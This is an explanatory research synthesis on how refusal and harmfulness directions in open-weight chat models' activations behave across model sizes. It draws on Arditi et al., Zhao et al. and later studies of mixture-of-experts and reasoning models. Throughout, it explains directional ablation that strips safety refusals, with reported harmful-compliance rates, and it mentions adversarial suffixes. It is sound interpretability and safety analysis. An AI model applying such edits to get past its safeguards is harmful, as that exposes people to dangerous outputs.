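# How harmfulness and refusal directions change with model size in chat models

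## Directions in a chat model's activations, and what "scale" means

A chat model is a language model that its developer first trained on raw text and then trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. If the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), the model is "open-weight", and anyone can download it and record its internal state while it processes a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied thirteen open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters and found, in each model's internal state, one direction that largely controls refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argued that a different direction tracks whether the request is harmful, which need not match whether the model refuses it.

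Measuring how the two directions change as models grow first requires defining "direction" and "growth."

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the model holds a vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a fixed entry from a lookup table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The second comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on that one token's vector alone. Arditi and colleagues write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, so that one layer amounts to

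$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

After the last layer the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds to a token's vector rather than overwriting it, so what an early layer contributes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and they call its value at one token and one layer an activation. The number of entries in an activation is the hidden width. In Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, the hidden width is 3,584, so every activation is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

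A base model has had only the first round of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Chat training then teaches it to answer requests, using a fixed format called the chat template. The template places one or more marker tokens before the user's request to open the user's turn, and others after it to close that turn and open the assistant's.

The research repeatedly uses two positions in this format. One is the last token of the request, and the other is the last of the template tokens that follow it, where the model starts generating its reply. Attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones, which in both cases include the whole request, so the activation at either position can carry information about all of it.

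Zhao and colleagues tested whether the trailing template tokens affect refusal by removing them. On AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Meta's Llama-2 Chat 7B, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B, and from 96% to 58.9% in Meta's Llama-3 Instruct 8B. Some of the drop may only reflect an unfamiliar format, since chat training always included these tokens. Still, the result is a reason to look for refusal at the template tokens and for harmfulness just before them, at the end of the request.

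### From two averages to a direction

The usual way to find a direction is the difference in means. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and averaged the activations of each set, separately for every layer and every template token after the request. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector $r$, whose length is the distance between the two averages. Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, which has length 1 and keeps only the direction.

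With $\hat{r}$ in hand, a researcher can do three things to an activation $x$:

- Projection multiplies $x$ and $\hat{r}$ entry by entry and sums the results, written $\hat{r}^\top x$. The answer is one number, the component of $x$ along the direction.
- Steering adds a multiple of the direction to $x$. Arditi and colleagues add $r$ itself, at one layer and at every token.
- Directional ablation subtracts the component, $x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^\top x$, which leaves zero along $\hat{r}$. Arditi and colleagues apply it at every layer and every token, so that no later layer can put the component back.

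Suppose activations have only two dimensions, and that harmful prompts average (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference in means is (2, 0), and the unit vector in that direction is (1, 0). A new request with the activation (2.8, 1.4) has a projection of 2.8 × 1 + 1.4 × 0 = 2.8, close to the harmful prompts' average projection of 3. Ablation subtracts 2.8 × (1, 0) from the activation and leaves (0, 1.4).

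| Activation | Projection | After steering by (2, 0) | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful mean (3, 1) | 3 | (5, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Harmless mean (1, 1) | 1 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| New request (2.8, 1.4) | 2.8 | (4.8, 1.4) | (0, 1.4) |

Steering moves the average harmless prompt exactly onto the harmful mean, so we expect the model to refuse there. Ablation moves both means to the same point, (0, 1), so the first coordinate no longer distinguishes them. Because that point is not the harmless mean, ablation also moves ordinary harmless prompts and could in principle damage the model's answers to them. Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by discarding any candidate direction whose removal changed the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts by more than a set limit.

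Ablation leaves the second coordinate unchanged. In Qwen2.5-7B, it would leave 3,583 dimensions unchanged, along with any information they carry.

A linear probe is a classifier that uses the same activations without changing the model. It computes a weighted sum $w^\top x + b$ and classifies the request as harmful when the sum is above zero. In the example, $w$ = (1, 0) and $b$ = −2 put the boundary halfway between the means, and the new request scores 0.8, on the harmful side. On real data, a fitting procedure chooses the weights from labelled examples. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) uses logistic regression on the activation of a single token, which for Qwen2.5-7B means 3,584 weights, one per entry. The fitted weights need not point along the difference in means, because they also depend on how the prompts scatter around their averages. Researchers then score the probe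 on prompts outside its training set, usually by AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

An accurate probe shows that the activation contains information about harm that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that later layers use this information to produce the reply. Steering and ablation test whether they do, by changing the activation and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour. Much of the confusion about "the harm direction" comes from treating evidence that the information is present as evidence that the model uses it, or vice versa.

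### What changes when a model is bigger

Model size, as in "7B" or "72B", is the number of parameters in billions. Other properties change along with it. The Qwen chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested have 24 layers at 1.8B, 32 at 7B, 40 at 14B and 80 at 72B. Larger models usually have a wider residual stream. They are also more capable in general. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same four Qwen models score 43.1, 56.8, 65.9 and 77.2. Developers may also train larger models on more text or put more work into their safety training.

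Differences in width and depth can change a measurement without any change in how the model represents harm. A wider activation gives a probe more weights to fit. A deeper model has more layers to search for a refusal direction, and the best of many candidates tends to look better than the best of a few. "The same layer" also has no clear meaning across a 24-layer and an 80-layer network, so researchers choose a layer separately for each model.

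The effect of size is even harder to isolate when comparing models from different families. A family is one developer's model line in several sizes, which typically share a template and a general recipe. Between families, these change along with the parameter count. In the set that Arditi and colleagues used, the developers of Qwen and Yi had taught refusal by fine-tuning on examples, while those of Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 had used preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the better-rated of several answers. Parameter counts also aren't comparable across generations. Llama-3 8B scores 65.8 on MMLU, slightly above Llama-2 70B's 63.0, with about a ninth of the parameters.

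Model families also differ when size barely varies. Zhao and colleagues removed the template tokens from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, and the models' refusal rates afterwards ranged from 58.9% to 85.3%. Someone comparing a small Llama-3 with a large Llama-2 on that measure could easily mistake a difference between families for an effect of scale.

Wu and Wei provide the clearest numbers on this point, though for base models and a different task (telling true statements from false ones). They trained probes on five model families and measured probe error, defined as 1 minus AUROC. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 and by 0.93 in Ministral-3, with the other three families in between. At those rates, an eightfold increase in size would cut the error by 56% in Qwen3.5 and by 20% in Ministral-3, so a single trend line through all the models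 would describe neither family. If the small models came from a family with low error and the large ones from a family with high error, the pooled line could even show error rising with size.

Comparing several sizes of one model family gives better evidence, but size is still confounded with other factors, because width, depth and capability all increase together and training may differ too. Arditi and colleagues list one type of safety training per family, but the 1.8B and 72B models may not have had the same examples in the same amounts. Wu and Wei avoid this problem by using base models, so their results can't support conclusions about refusal training. A clean test would require a developer to train several sizes on the same text and the same safety data. Both teams had to use models that companies had released, and any difference between small and large released models could be due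 to size itself or to anything else that changed with it.

### Seventy-two billion parameters in late 2026

The largest models in this research have about 72 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open-weight models of late 2026. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion in total, according to its model card. That is about 39 times as many, but the ratio overstates the gap because the models use their parameters differently.

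A dense model, such as any of the thirteen in the refusal study, runs all its layers' parameters on every token. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In nearly all of its layers, many small networks, called experts, replace the single MLP, and only a few of them run for any one token. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering paper on running the model faster, describes how the experts are chosen. A component called the router takes the token's activation, which is 7,168 numbers wide, and uses a linear map to compute a score for each of 896 experts. It adds a correction to each score, keeps the sixteen highest and weights those experts' outputs accordingly. Two other experts run for every token. The parameters used to process a given token are called the active parameters. Kimi K3 has 104 billion of them, under 4% of its total.

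By active parameter count, a dense 72B model is not small. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total parameters and 49 billion active. Amazon's first open-weight model has 1.1 trillion total and 55 billion active, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026). Of the leading large models in Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)* (November 2026), only Kimi K3.1 Pro (104 billion) and Qwen3.8 (95 billion) have more than 72 billion active parameters.

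| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 72B model | 72 billion | 72 billion |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

Neither count determines the width of the residual stream, the space that contains the directions. A.X K2, a model from the Korean government's "sovereign AI" project, has 688 billion parameters, a quarter of Kimi K3's total. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives its width as 7,168, the same as Kimi K3's. A.X K2 grew from its predecessor mainly by increasing the number of experts per layer from 192 to 256, which adds parameters without widening the residual stream.

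Mixture-of-experts models raise a second difficulty in extrapolating from 72B. The router computes its scores from the activation, so erasing a direction could change which experts run as well as the input they receive. Results from dense models may carry over to mixture-of-experts models, but parameter count alone is not enough to assume that they do.

### Reading harm and erasing refusal

The question about scale has two parts. The first is whether a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless requests with fewer mistakes in larger models. The second is whether removing one direction from the activations leaves less refusal in a large model than in a small one.

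A harmfulness direction can become easier to find in a larger model without becoming easier to remove. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the harmful mean moves from (3, 1) to (9, 1) in a larger model, while the prompts scatter around their means as before. A probe now makes far fewer mistakes, but ablation still moves the harmful mean to (0, 1), because it sets the first coordinate to zero whatever its starting value. Refusal then disappears if the layers that produce it use only the first coordinate, but some of it survives if they also use the second, however far apart the means were before ablation.

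The two halves therefore need separate measurements, ideally on the same models. The first is a probe's error on unfamiliar requests, and the second is how often the models still refuse after ablation.

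## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models from 1.8B to 72B

A refusal direction is a direction in a chat model's activations with two causal effects. Erasing it stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues call a direction with the first effect necessary for refusal and one with the second sufficient. They found a single direction with both effects in each of their thirteen models.

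Either test alone could be misleading. Removing a direction may stop refusals only because it damages the activations so badly that the model no longer writes coherent answers. Adding a large enough multiple of a direction may trigger refusals even if that direction plays no part when the model refuses on its own. A direction that passes both tests, and whose removal leaves the model's other behaviour mostly unchanged, is much more likely to be one the model uses to refuse.

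The team offered this as an existence proof and did not look for a trend with size. But the paper's appendices list results for each model separately, with two to four sizes in each of five families, so the results can also be used to compare model sizes.

### Choosing one vector out of hundreds

The models are the chat versions of Qwen (1.8B, 7B, 14B and 72B), Yi (6B and 34B), Gemma (2B and 7B), Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) and Llama-3 (8B and 70B). The team took its 128 harmful training prompts from three public collections, AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023, and its 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. It used up to 32 more prompts of each kind as a validation set to choose between candidate directions.

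There are many candidates, because every combination of a layer and a template token after the request has its own difference in means. With five such tokens, a 24-layer model has 120 candidates and an 80-layer model has 400. Generating and grading full answers for each of them would take too long, so the team used a shortcut. Models in a given family tend to open their refusals with the same one or two tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of those tokens, and $p_t$ the probability that the model gives to token $t$ as the first token of its reply. Then

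$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{log-odds of refusal} = \log \frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1 - P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance of opening with a refusal token, +2 means about 88%, and −5 means about 0.7%.

For each candidate direction, the team computed three numbers on the validation prompts:

- the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts after ablating the direction;
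- the average log-odds of refusal on harmless prompts after adding it;
- the KL divergence, which measures how far ablation shifts the next-token probabilities on harmless prompts.

The selection rule picks the candidate with the lowest log-odds after ablation, subject to three conditions. The log-odds after addition must be above zero, the KL divergence must be below 0.1, and the direction must come from the first 80% of the layers.

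The layer condition excludes directions near the end of the network because some of them correspond closely to particular output tokens, and erasing one of those might only stop the model from writing "I". The team also checked for this directly in Llama-3 8B. With the direction erased, the model could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when a user asked it to, so the ablation had not simply blocked the words.

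### Refusal before and after

The test prompts were 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. JailbreakBench covers ten categories of harm, including malware and disinformation. None of the test prompts overlapped with the training or validation prompts.

Each reply got two scores. The refusal score is 1 if the reply contains any of twelve stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if Llama Guard 2, a classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, labels the reply safe.

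Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and usually answered the harmless ones. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals and led to unsafe replies, and adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the average refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15.

The difference between 0.01 and 0.15 means that at least 14% of the replies contained no stock refusal but were still safe by the classifier's standard. Some replies of this kind correct a false premise in the request. Conversely, in one reported reply, Qwen 72B began with a stock refusal and then went along with the request. The refusal score alone is therefore a rough measure. With 100 prompts, its standard error can reach 5 percentage points, so a small difference between two model sizes could easily be noise.

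The team found further support without intervening in the activations. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually meaningless to a human reader, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when appended to it. The team ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B three times: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction in the unchanged and random-suffix runs. With the adversarial suffix, they aligned about as weakly as they do for harmless requests, and the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. So the signal along the direction also weakened when a suffix stopped the model from refusing. This test used only one adversarial suffix on the smallest of the thirteen models, so it doesn't show how the effect varies with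 model size.

Erasing the direction did little damage to the models' general abilities. In the largest model of each family, the change in MMLU score ranged from −1.4 points (Yi 34B) to +0.1 (Gemma 7B and Llama-2 70B). The clearest exception among all thirteen was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics.

By contrast, accuracy fell in every model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss.

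### The thirteen models sorted by size

For each model, the table lists the layer the chosen direction came from, the log-odds of refusal after each intervention, and the change in TruthfulQA accuracy when the direction is erased.

| Model | Layer | Log-odds after ablation (harmful prompts) | Log-odds after addition (harmless prompts) | TruthfulQA change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 (63%) | −4.4 | 1.6 | −4.6 |
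| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 (53%) | −5.4 | 1.1 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 (58%) | −5.1 | 1.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 (78%) | −4.2 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 (63%) | −6.7 | 2.0 | −5.9 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 (62%) | −11.1 | 1.9 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 (56%) | −14.4 | 6.7 | −5.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 (50%) | −12.2 | 6.9 | −2.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 (44%) | −5.3 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 (65%) | −4.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
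| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 (26%) | −4.6 | 5.2 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 (38%) | −9.7 | 7.7 | −3.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 (31%) | −7.8 | 0.13 | −2.3 |

The log-odds of refusal after ablation fall clearly with model size only in Yi, so the results don't show that refusal generally becomes easier to erase in larger models. In the other four families, the largest model's log-odds are slightly higher than the smallest's, which would mean that ablation suppresses refusal a little less. This is weak evidence of a trend, because if size had no effect and each family were equally likely to go up or down, at least four of the five would change in the same direction with probability 3/8. In Qwen, the family with the most sizes, the log-odds fall and then rise, and all four values correspond to a probability of roughly 0.5% to 1.4% that the reply opens with a refusal token.

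Log-odds after ablation differ far more between families than within them. Gemma 2B and Qwen 1.8B are almost the same size, but their log-odds are 10 apart. The biggest gap within any family is 4.4, in Yi.

Addition shows the largest contrast in the table, with a score of 7.7 in Llama-3 8B and 0.13 in Llama-3 70B. These convert to probabilities of over 99.9% and about 53%. The selection rule maximises the effect of ablation and only requires the addition score to be above zero, a condition that the direction chosen in Llama-3 70B barely meets. Another candidate might induce refusal much more strongly in the same model but have been rejected for doing slightly worse under ablation, so the low score doesn't establish that the larger model resists being pushed into refusal. No other family shows a similar pattern. The score is nearly flat in Qwen, Yi and Gemma, and in Llama-2 it drops at 13B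 and recovers at 70B.

The addition scores do vary with the type of safety training. All six Qwen and Yi models, whose developers taught refusal with example answers, score between 1.1 and 2.0. The Gemma and Llama models, whose developers used preference optimisation, score between 2.8 and 7.7, except for Llama-3 70B. Five families are too few to separate the effect of training type from other differences between developers.

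Relative depth shows no clearer trend. The direction comes from the first third of the network in both 70B Llama models and from the last quarter in Qwen 72B, although all three have 80 layers. In Qwen 72B it comes from layer 62, one layer before the last that the selection rule allows, so the best-scoring direction might be in an even later layer.

TruthfulQA is the only column in which all five families show the same trend with size. The loss from erasing the refusal direction shrinks with each larger model in a family, from 4.6 points to 1.4 in Qwen and from 3.7 to 1.0 in Llama-2. If the order within each family were random, the chance of this happening in all five would be 1 in 1,152. The team reports about a dozen measures per model, so the chance of finding a rising or falling trend this consistent by luck in at least one of them is about one in fifty. That is fairly strong evidence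 of a trend, but in a side effect of erasure rather than in refusal.

The team also measured how well each model predicted text it had written itself. Erasing the refusal direction worsened these predictions more in the largest Qwen and Yi models than in the smallest ones, but less in the largest Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. So erasure doesn't generally do less damage in larger models, and the trend on TruthfulQA seems specific to the sort of question in that benchmark. Perhaps larger models rely less on the refusal direction to reject a false claim because they encode the relevant facts more reliably, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

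### Harmful requests answered after erasure

Log-odds describe only the first token of a reply. The team also graded six of the thirteen models on their full replies to 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark for attacks on safety training. HarmBench includes a classifier that labels whether a reply complies with the harmful request.

The benchmark's rules call for each model's default system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, whereas Qwen's is one sentence that doesn't mention safety. The team ran the test with and without these prompts.

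| Model | Intact, with system prompt | Erased, with system prompt | Erased, without system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the system prompt, refusal looks much harder to remove from larger Llama-2 models. The 7B model answered 36 of the 159 requests, and the 70B model answered 7. Without the system prompt, the 7B, 13B and 70B models answered 127, 97 and 100. The drop from 7B to 13B is larger than chance would easily produce, but the count barely changes from 13B to 70B, a further fivefold increase in size.

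Qwen shows no trend under either condition. Its results range from 74.8% to 84.3%, and each figure has a standard error of about 3 points.

In Llama-2, the system prompt matters more than model size. When Arditi and colleagues tried twelve system prompt settings on the 7B model with the direction erased, it answered an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. That standard deviation is larger than the gap between 7B and 70B under the default prompt. For Qwen 7B, the same twelve settings gave an average of 76.7% and a standard deviation of only 5.9 points. The wording of Llama-2's prompt doesn't fully explain the difference, because Qwen 7B and 14B still answered 75.5% and 78.0% of requests with that prompt.

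The results without a system prompt are more relevant to the refusal direction. The team's listed chat templates contain no system prompt, so the direction reflects how a model treats a request on its own. An explicit instruction to be safe may produce refusals through another mechanism, which erasing this direction would not necessarily block. If so, the steep decline in Llama-2 could mean that its larger models follow written instructions better. Without the system prompt, there is only one drop, in one family, and the Qwen results contradict it.

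### What a search for the best direction can't measure

Finding a working direction in all thirteen models doesn't show that refusal is equally easy to erase at every size, because the selection procedure succeeds whenever at least one of a hundred or more candidates meets the conditions. The result doesn't show how many other candidates would have done as well. To measure ease, a researcher would need the share of candidates that pass at each size, and how much refusal remains after erasing a random direction instead.

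The chosen direction may also not be unique. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) report in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that steering along any of several geometrically distinct directions has nearly the same effect on refusal.

The wider search in deeper models should also make refusal look easier to remove from them than it is, because the log-odds after ablation are the lowest that the team found on at most 32 validation prompts. In four of the five families, ablation still appears to work slightly less well in larger models, and correcting for the wider search would strengthen the case for that pattern. The evidence is weak, though, because the differences are small and the size of the correction is unknown.

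The log-odds also depend on a model's opening words. The team used "I" and "As" as the refusal tokens for Qwen, and a single token for each of the other families. If a model also begins helpful answers with "I", its log-odds will stay fairly high even after it stops refusing, unlike those of a model that begins them with "Sure". This could account for part of the gap between Qwen and Gemma.

The token set is the same for all models in a family, which helps only if large and small models refuse in similar words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase their refusals, found that this varies by family. Llama models of 8B and 70B differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points across the features it counted. Between Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B, the average difference was 8.7 points, and the share of refusals containing an apology or regret rose from 14% to 61%. These Qwen models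 are newer than the ones in the refusal-direction study, but a shift like that could change the log-odds of a fixed set of opening tokens even if the model refuses just as often.

The published scores also give the log-odds after each intervention but not before, so they don't show how far ablation moved each model. A large model that refused more firmly at the start and ended at the same −4.4 would have changed more.

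### Whether the direction means "refuse" or "harm"

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they say it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing with a simple name. Their method can't show which of these it represents, because it contrasts harmful prompts that the model refuses with harmless prompts that it answers, so harm and refusal always occur together.

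Base models have not been trained to refuse, so they help show whether the direction predates chat training. For four models, the team took the direction from the chat version and measured how closely the base version's activations aligned with it. The alignment was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat versions. Activations along this direction therefore already distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones before chat training, and the team concludes that chat training made use of this distinction for refusal.

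In the reverse experiment, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) derived directions from base models and erased them in the corresponding chat models. The effect varied by model. In Gemma-2 9B, erasing the base model's direction only reduced refusal of harmful prompts from 0.98 to 0.87, while erasing the chat model's own direction reduced it to 0.00. In Qwen1.5 0.5B, erasing the base model's direction reduced refusal from 0.85 to 0.13, and erasing the chat model's own direction reduced it to 0.04.

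The paper counts both transfers as failures. That is clearly right for Gemma, but in the small Qwen model the transferred direction removed most of the refusals. Adding it to harmless prompts worked less well, raising refusal from 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.68 for the chat model's own direction. Chat training seems to build on something already in the base model and to change it by an amount that varies between models. With only two models, from different families, we can't tell whether size explains that variation.

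The same experiments also include a chat model with half a billion parameters, smaller than any of the thirteen. It has a direction that passes both causal tests, although the model still answers about a third of harmless prompts when that direction is added.

In OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a newer model, the refusal direction can lie very close to a separately measured harm direction. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.977 between them on activations from the prompt, where 1 would mean the same direction, but only 0.49 during the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. The paper treats this evidence as correlational because it comes from comparing directions, not from swapping activations between prompts. Still, it suggests that a direction that controls refusal in one model may mostly represent harmfulness, so comparing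 "the refusal direction" across model sizes could mean comparing different things.

### Mixture-of-experts models and models above 72B

A few studies have extended work on the refusal direction from dense networks to mixture-of-experts models such as GPT-OSS 20B. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) computed the direction in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B and subtracted it from the activations. With no system prompt, the share of 100 JailbreakBench requests that the models answered in full rose from 10% to 94% in GPT-OSS, from 46% to 92% in Mixtral and from 64% to 90% in OLMoE.

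The OLMoE result is weak evidence because that model refused so little to begin with. The other two results show that this kind of steering can work even though changing the activations may also change which experts are chosen. Marbut and colleagues tested only whether the direction suppresses refusal, so the sufficiency half of the definition remains untested in these models. All three models are smaller than 72B, even by total parameters. The team expects its results to carry over to full-size models but lacked the computing resources to test this.

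Safety benchmarks measure how often chat models of any size refuse, but they record only the replies. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) steered a chat model above 72B along a direction in its activations. The model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. They wanted to reduce its reluctance to discuss Chinese politics while preserving its refusal of harmful requests.

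García-Ferrero and colleagues' best method, a refined version of the difference in means, reduced a larger model's refusals on 340 political prompts from 92% to 24%, while the model still refused 99% of JailbreakBench requests. In two 4-billion-parameter models, the same method reduced political refusals to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. The researchers suspect that different kinds of refusal are separate in the larger model but merged in the smaller ones.

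That would be an important effect of scale, but the comparison is uneven. The 99% is the best result from eight combinations of method and training data that the team tried on the 80B model. The other seven left refusal of harmful requests between 81% and 92%, a range that overlaps little with the small models' results but comes close to the better ones. The team tried only the best combination on the small models. The 80B model also has a different architecture and slightly fewer active parameters than the small models.

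Many recent chat models reason in writing before they answer, but none of the thirteen did. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) applied directional ablation to four reasoning models and found that all four complied with more harmful requests afterwards, but damage to their general abilities was harder to avoid than in ordinary chat models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the decision to refuse can also change during the reasoning. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* describes seven harmless requests that the model refused when researchers started its reasoning with text that presented the request as suspicious. A direction taken from the tokens just before the reply may therefore capture only the model's initial tendency to refuse or comply.

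Preprint searches found no refusal-direction measurements on Llama-3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 235B or GPT-OSS 120B. None of the studies above ran both causal tests for harmful requests on a chat model larger than Qwen 72B.

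## The harmfulness direction, and how it is told apart from refusal

A harmfulness direction tracks whether a request is harmful, regardless of whether the model refuses it. It is hard to isolate because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the usual contrast between the two sets also picks up refusal.

Suppose that harm in a request adds a vector $u$ to the activation, and that an upcoming refusal adds a vector $v$. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful prompts and a share $q$ of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

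$$d = u + (p - q)\,v.$$

Llama-3 8B refuses 96% of the harmful instructions in AdvBench. If it answers every harmless prompt, the difference is $u + 0.96v$, which contains all of $u$ and nearly all of $v$. Adding more prompts of the same sort would give a more precise estimate of this sum but would not separate the two vectors.

Separating $u$ from $v$ requires prompts that the model handles wrongly. Harmful requests that it answers contribute $u$ without $v$, and harmless requests that it refuses contribute $v$ without $u$. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a user asks Llama-3 8B "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" and the model replies that it can't provide information on how to strangle options. The request is harmless because a strangle is a standard options trade.

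### Earlier readings of a single direction

Researchers first computed a single direction from harmful and harmless prompts at the last template token, and they disagreed about what it meant. According to Zhao and colleagues, *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2024) assumed that prompts cluster at this position by harmfulness. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) had found that steering along the refusal direction makes models refuse more, even when the request is benign. Some later work treated erasing the direction as making the model regard a harmful request as harmless.

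Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents. Ordinary prompts couldn't settle the disagreement over whether it represents harm or refusal, because in either case activations should align with it on harmful prompts, adding it should cause refusals, and erasing it should stop them.

### Where the model's mistakes fall

Zhao and colleagues used mistakes made by Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B to find out what the activations reflect at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the template.

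The harmless requests that the models refused came from XSTest, a set of safe questions containing alarming words such as "kill" or "strangle". Harmful requests that the models answered were harder to find, because the models refuse nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench. So the team added Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 classes of unsafe request, including some that models often answer.

At each layer, the team averaged the activations of refused harmful prompts and, separately, those of answered harmless prompts. It then scored the activation $h$ of every mishandled prompt by comparing it with the two averages:

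$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}}).$$

A cosine of 0 means that two vectors are at right angles. One average is taken over harmless prompts that the model answers, and the other over harmful prompts that it refuses. A harmless request that the model refuses resembles the first group in being harmless and the second in being refused. A negative score means that the request's activation is more like those of the first group, so harmfulness matters more than refusal at that position. A positive score means the reverse.

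At the last token of the request, the average scores separated requests by harmfulness in all three models and across all layers. Harmful requests that the models answered were grouped with the harmful ones they refused, and harmless requests that they refused were grouped with the harmless ones they answered. At the last template token, the average scores instead separated requests by whether the model refused them. This separation by refusal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2.

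The answered harmful requests are weaker evidence than they look, because the team searched for them separately at each position. For the end of the request, the team could count prompts that the model answers when the template tokens are missing, which are much more common than those it answers with the tokens present. Many of these prompts may be ordinary AdvBench requests, which would resemble other AdvBench requests whatever the position encodes. The refused XSTest prompts don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the two positions differ.

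### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position:

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \quad \text{(last token of the request)},$$

$$v_{\text{refuse}} = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}} \quad \text{(last template token)}.$$

In Llama-2, the average cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions is about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. For comparison, the activations of new instructions that the model refuses have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those of instructions it answers average −0.14.

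Both directions can still cause refusal. Steering Llama-3 along the harmfulness direction on harmless requests made it refuse up to 94% of them, at layer 9. Steering along the refusal direction raised this to 100%, at layer 11. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

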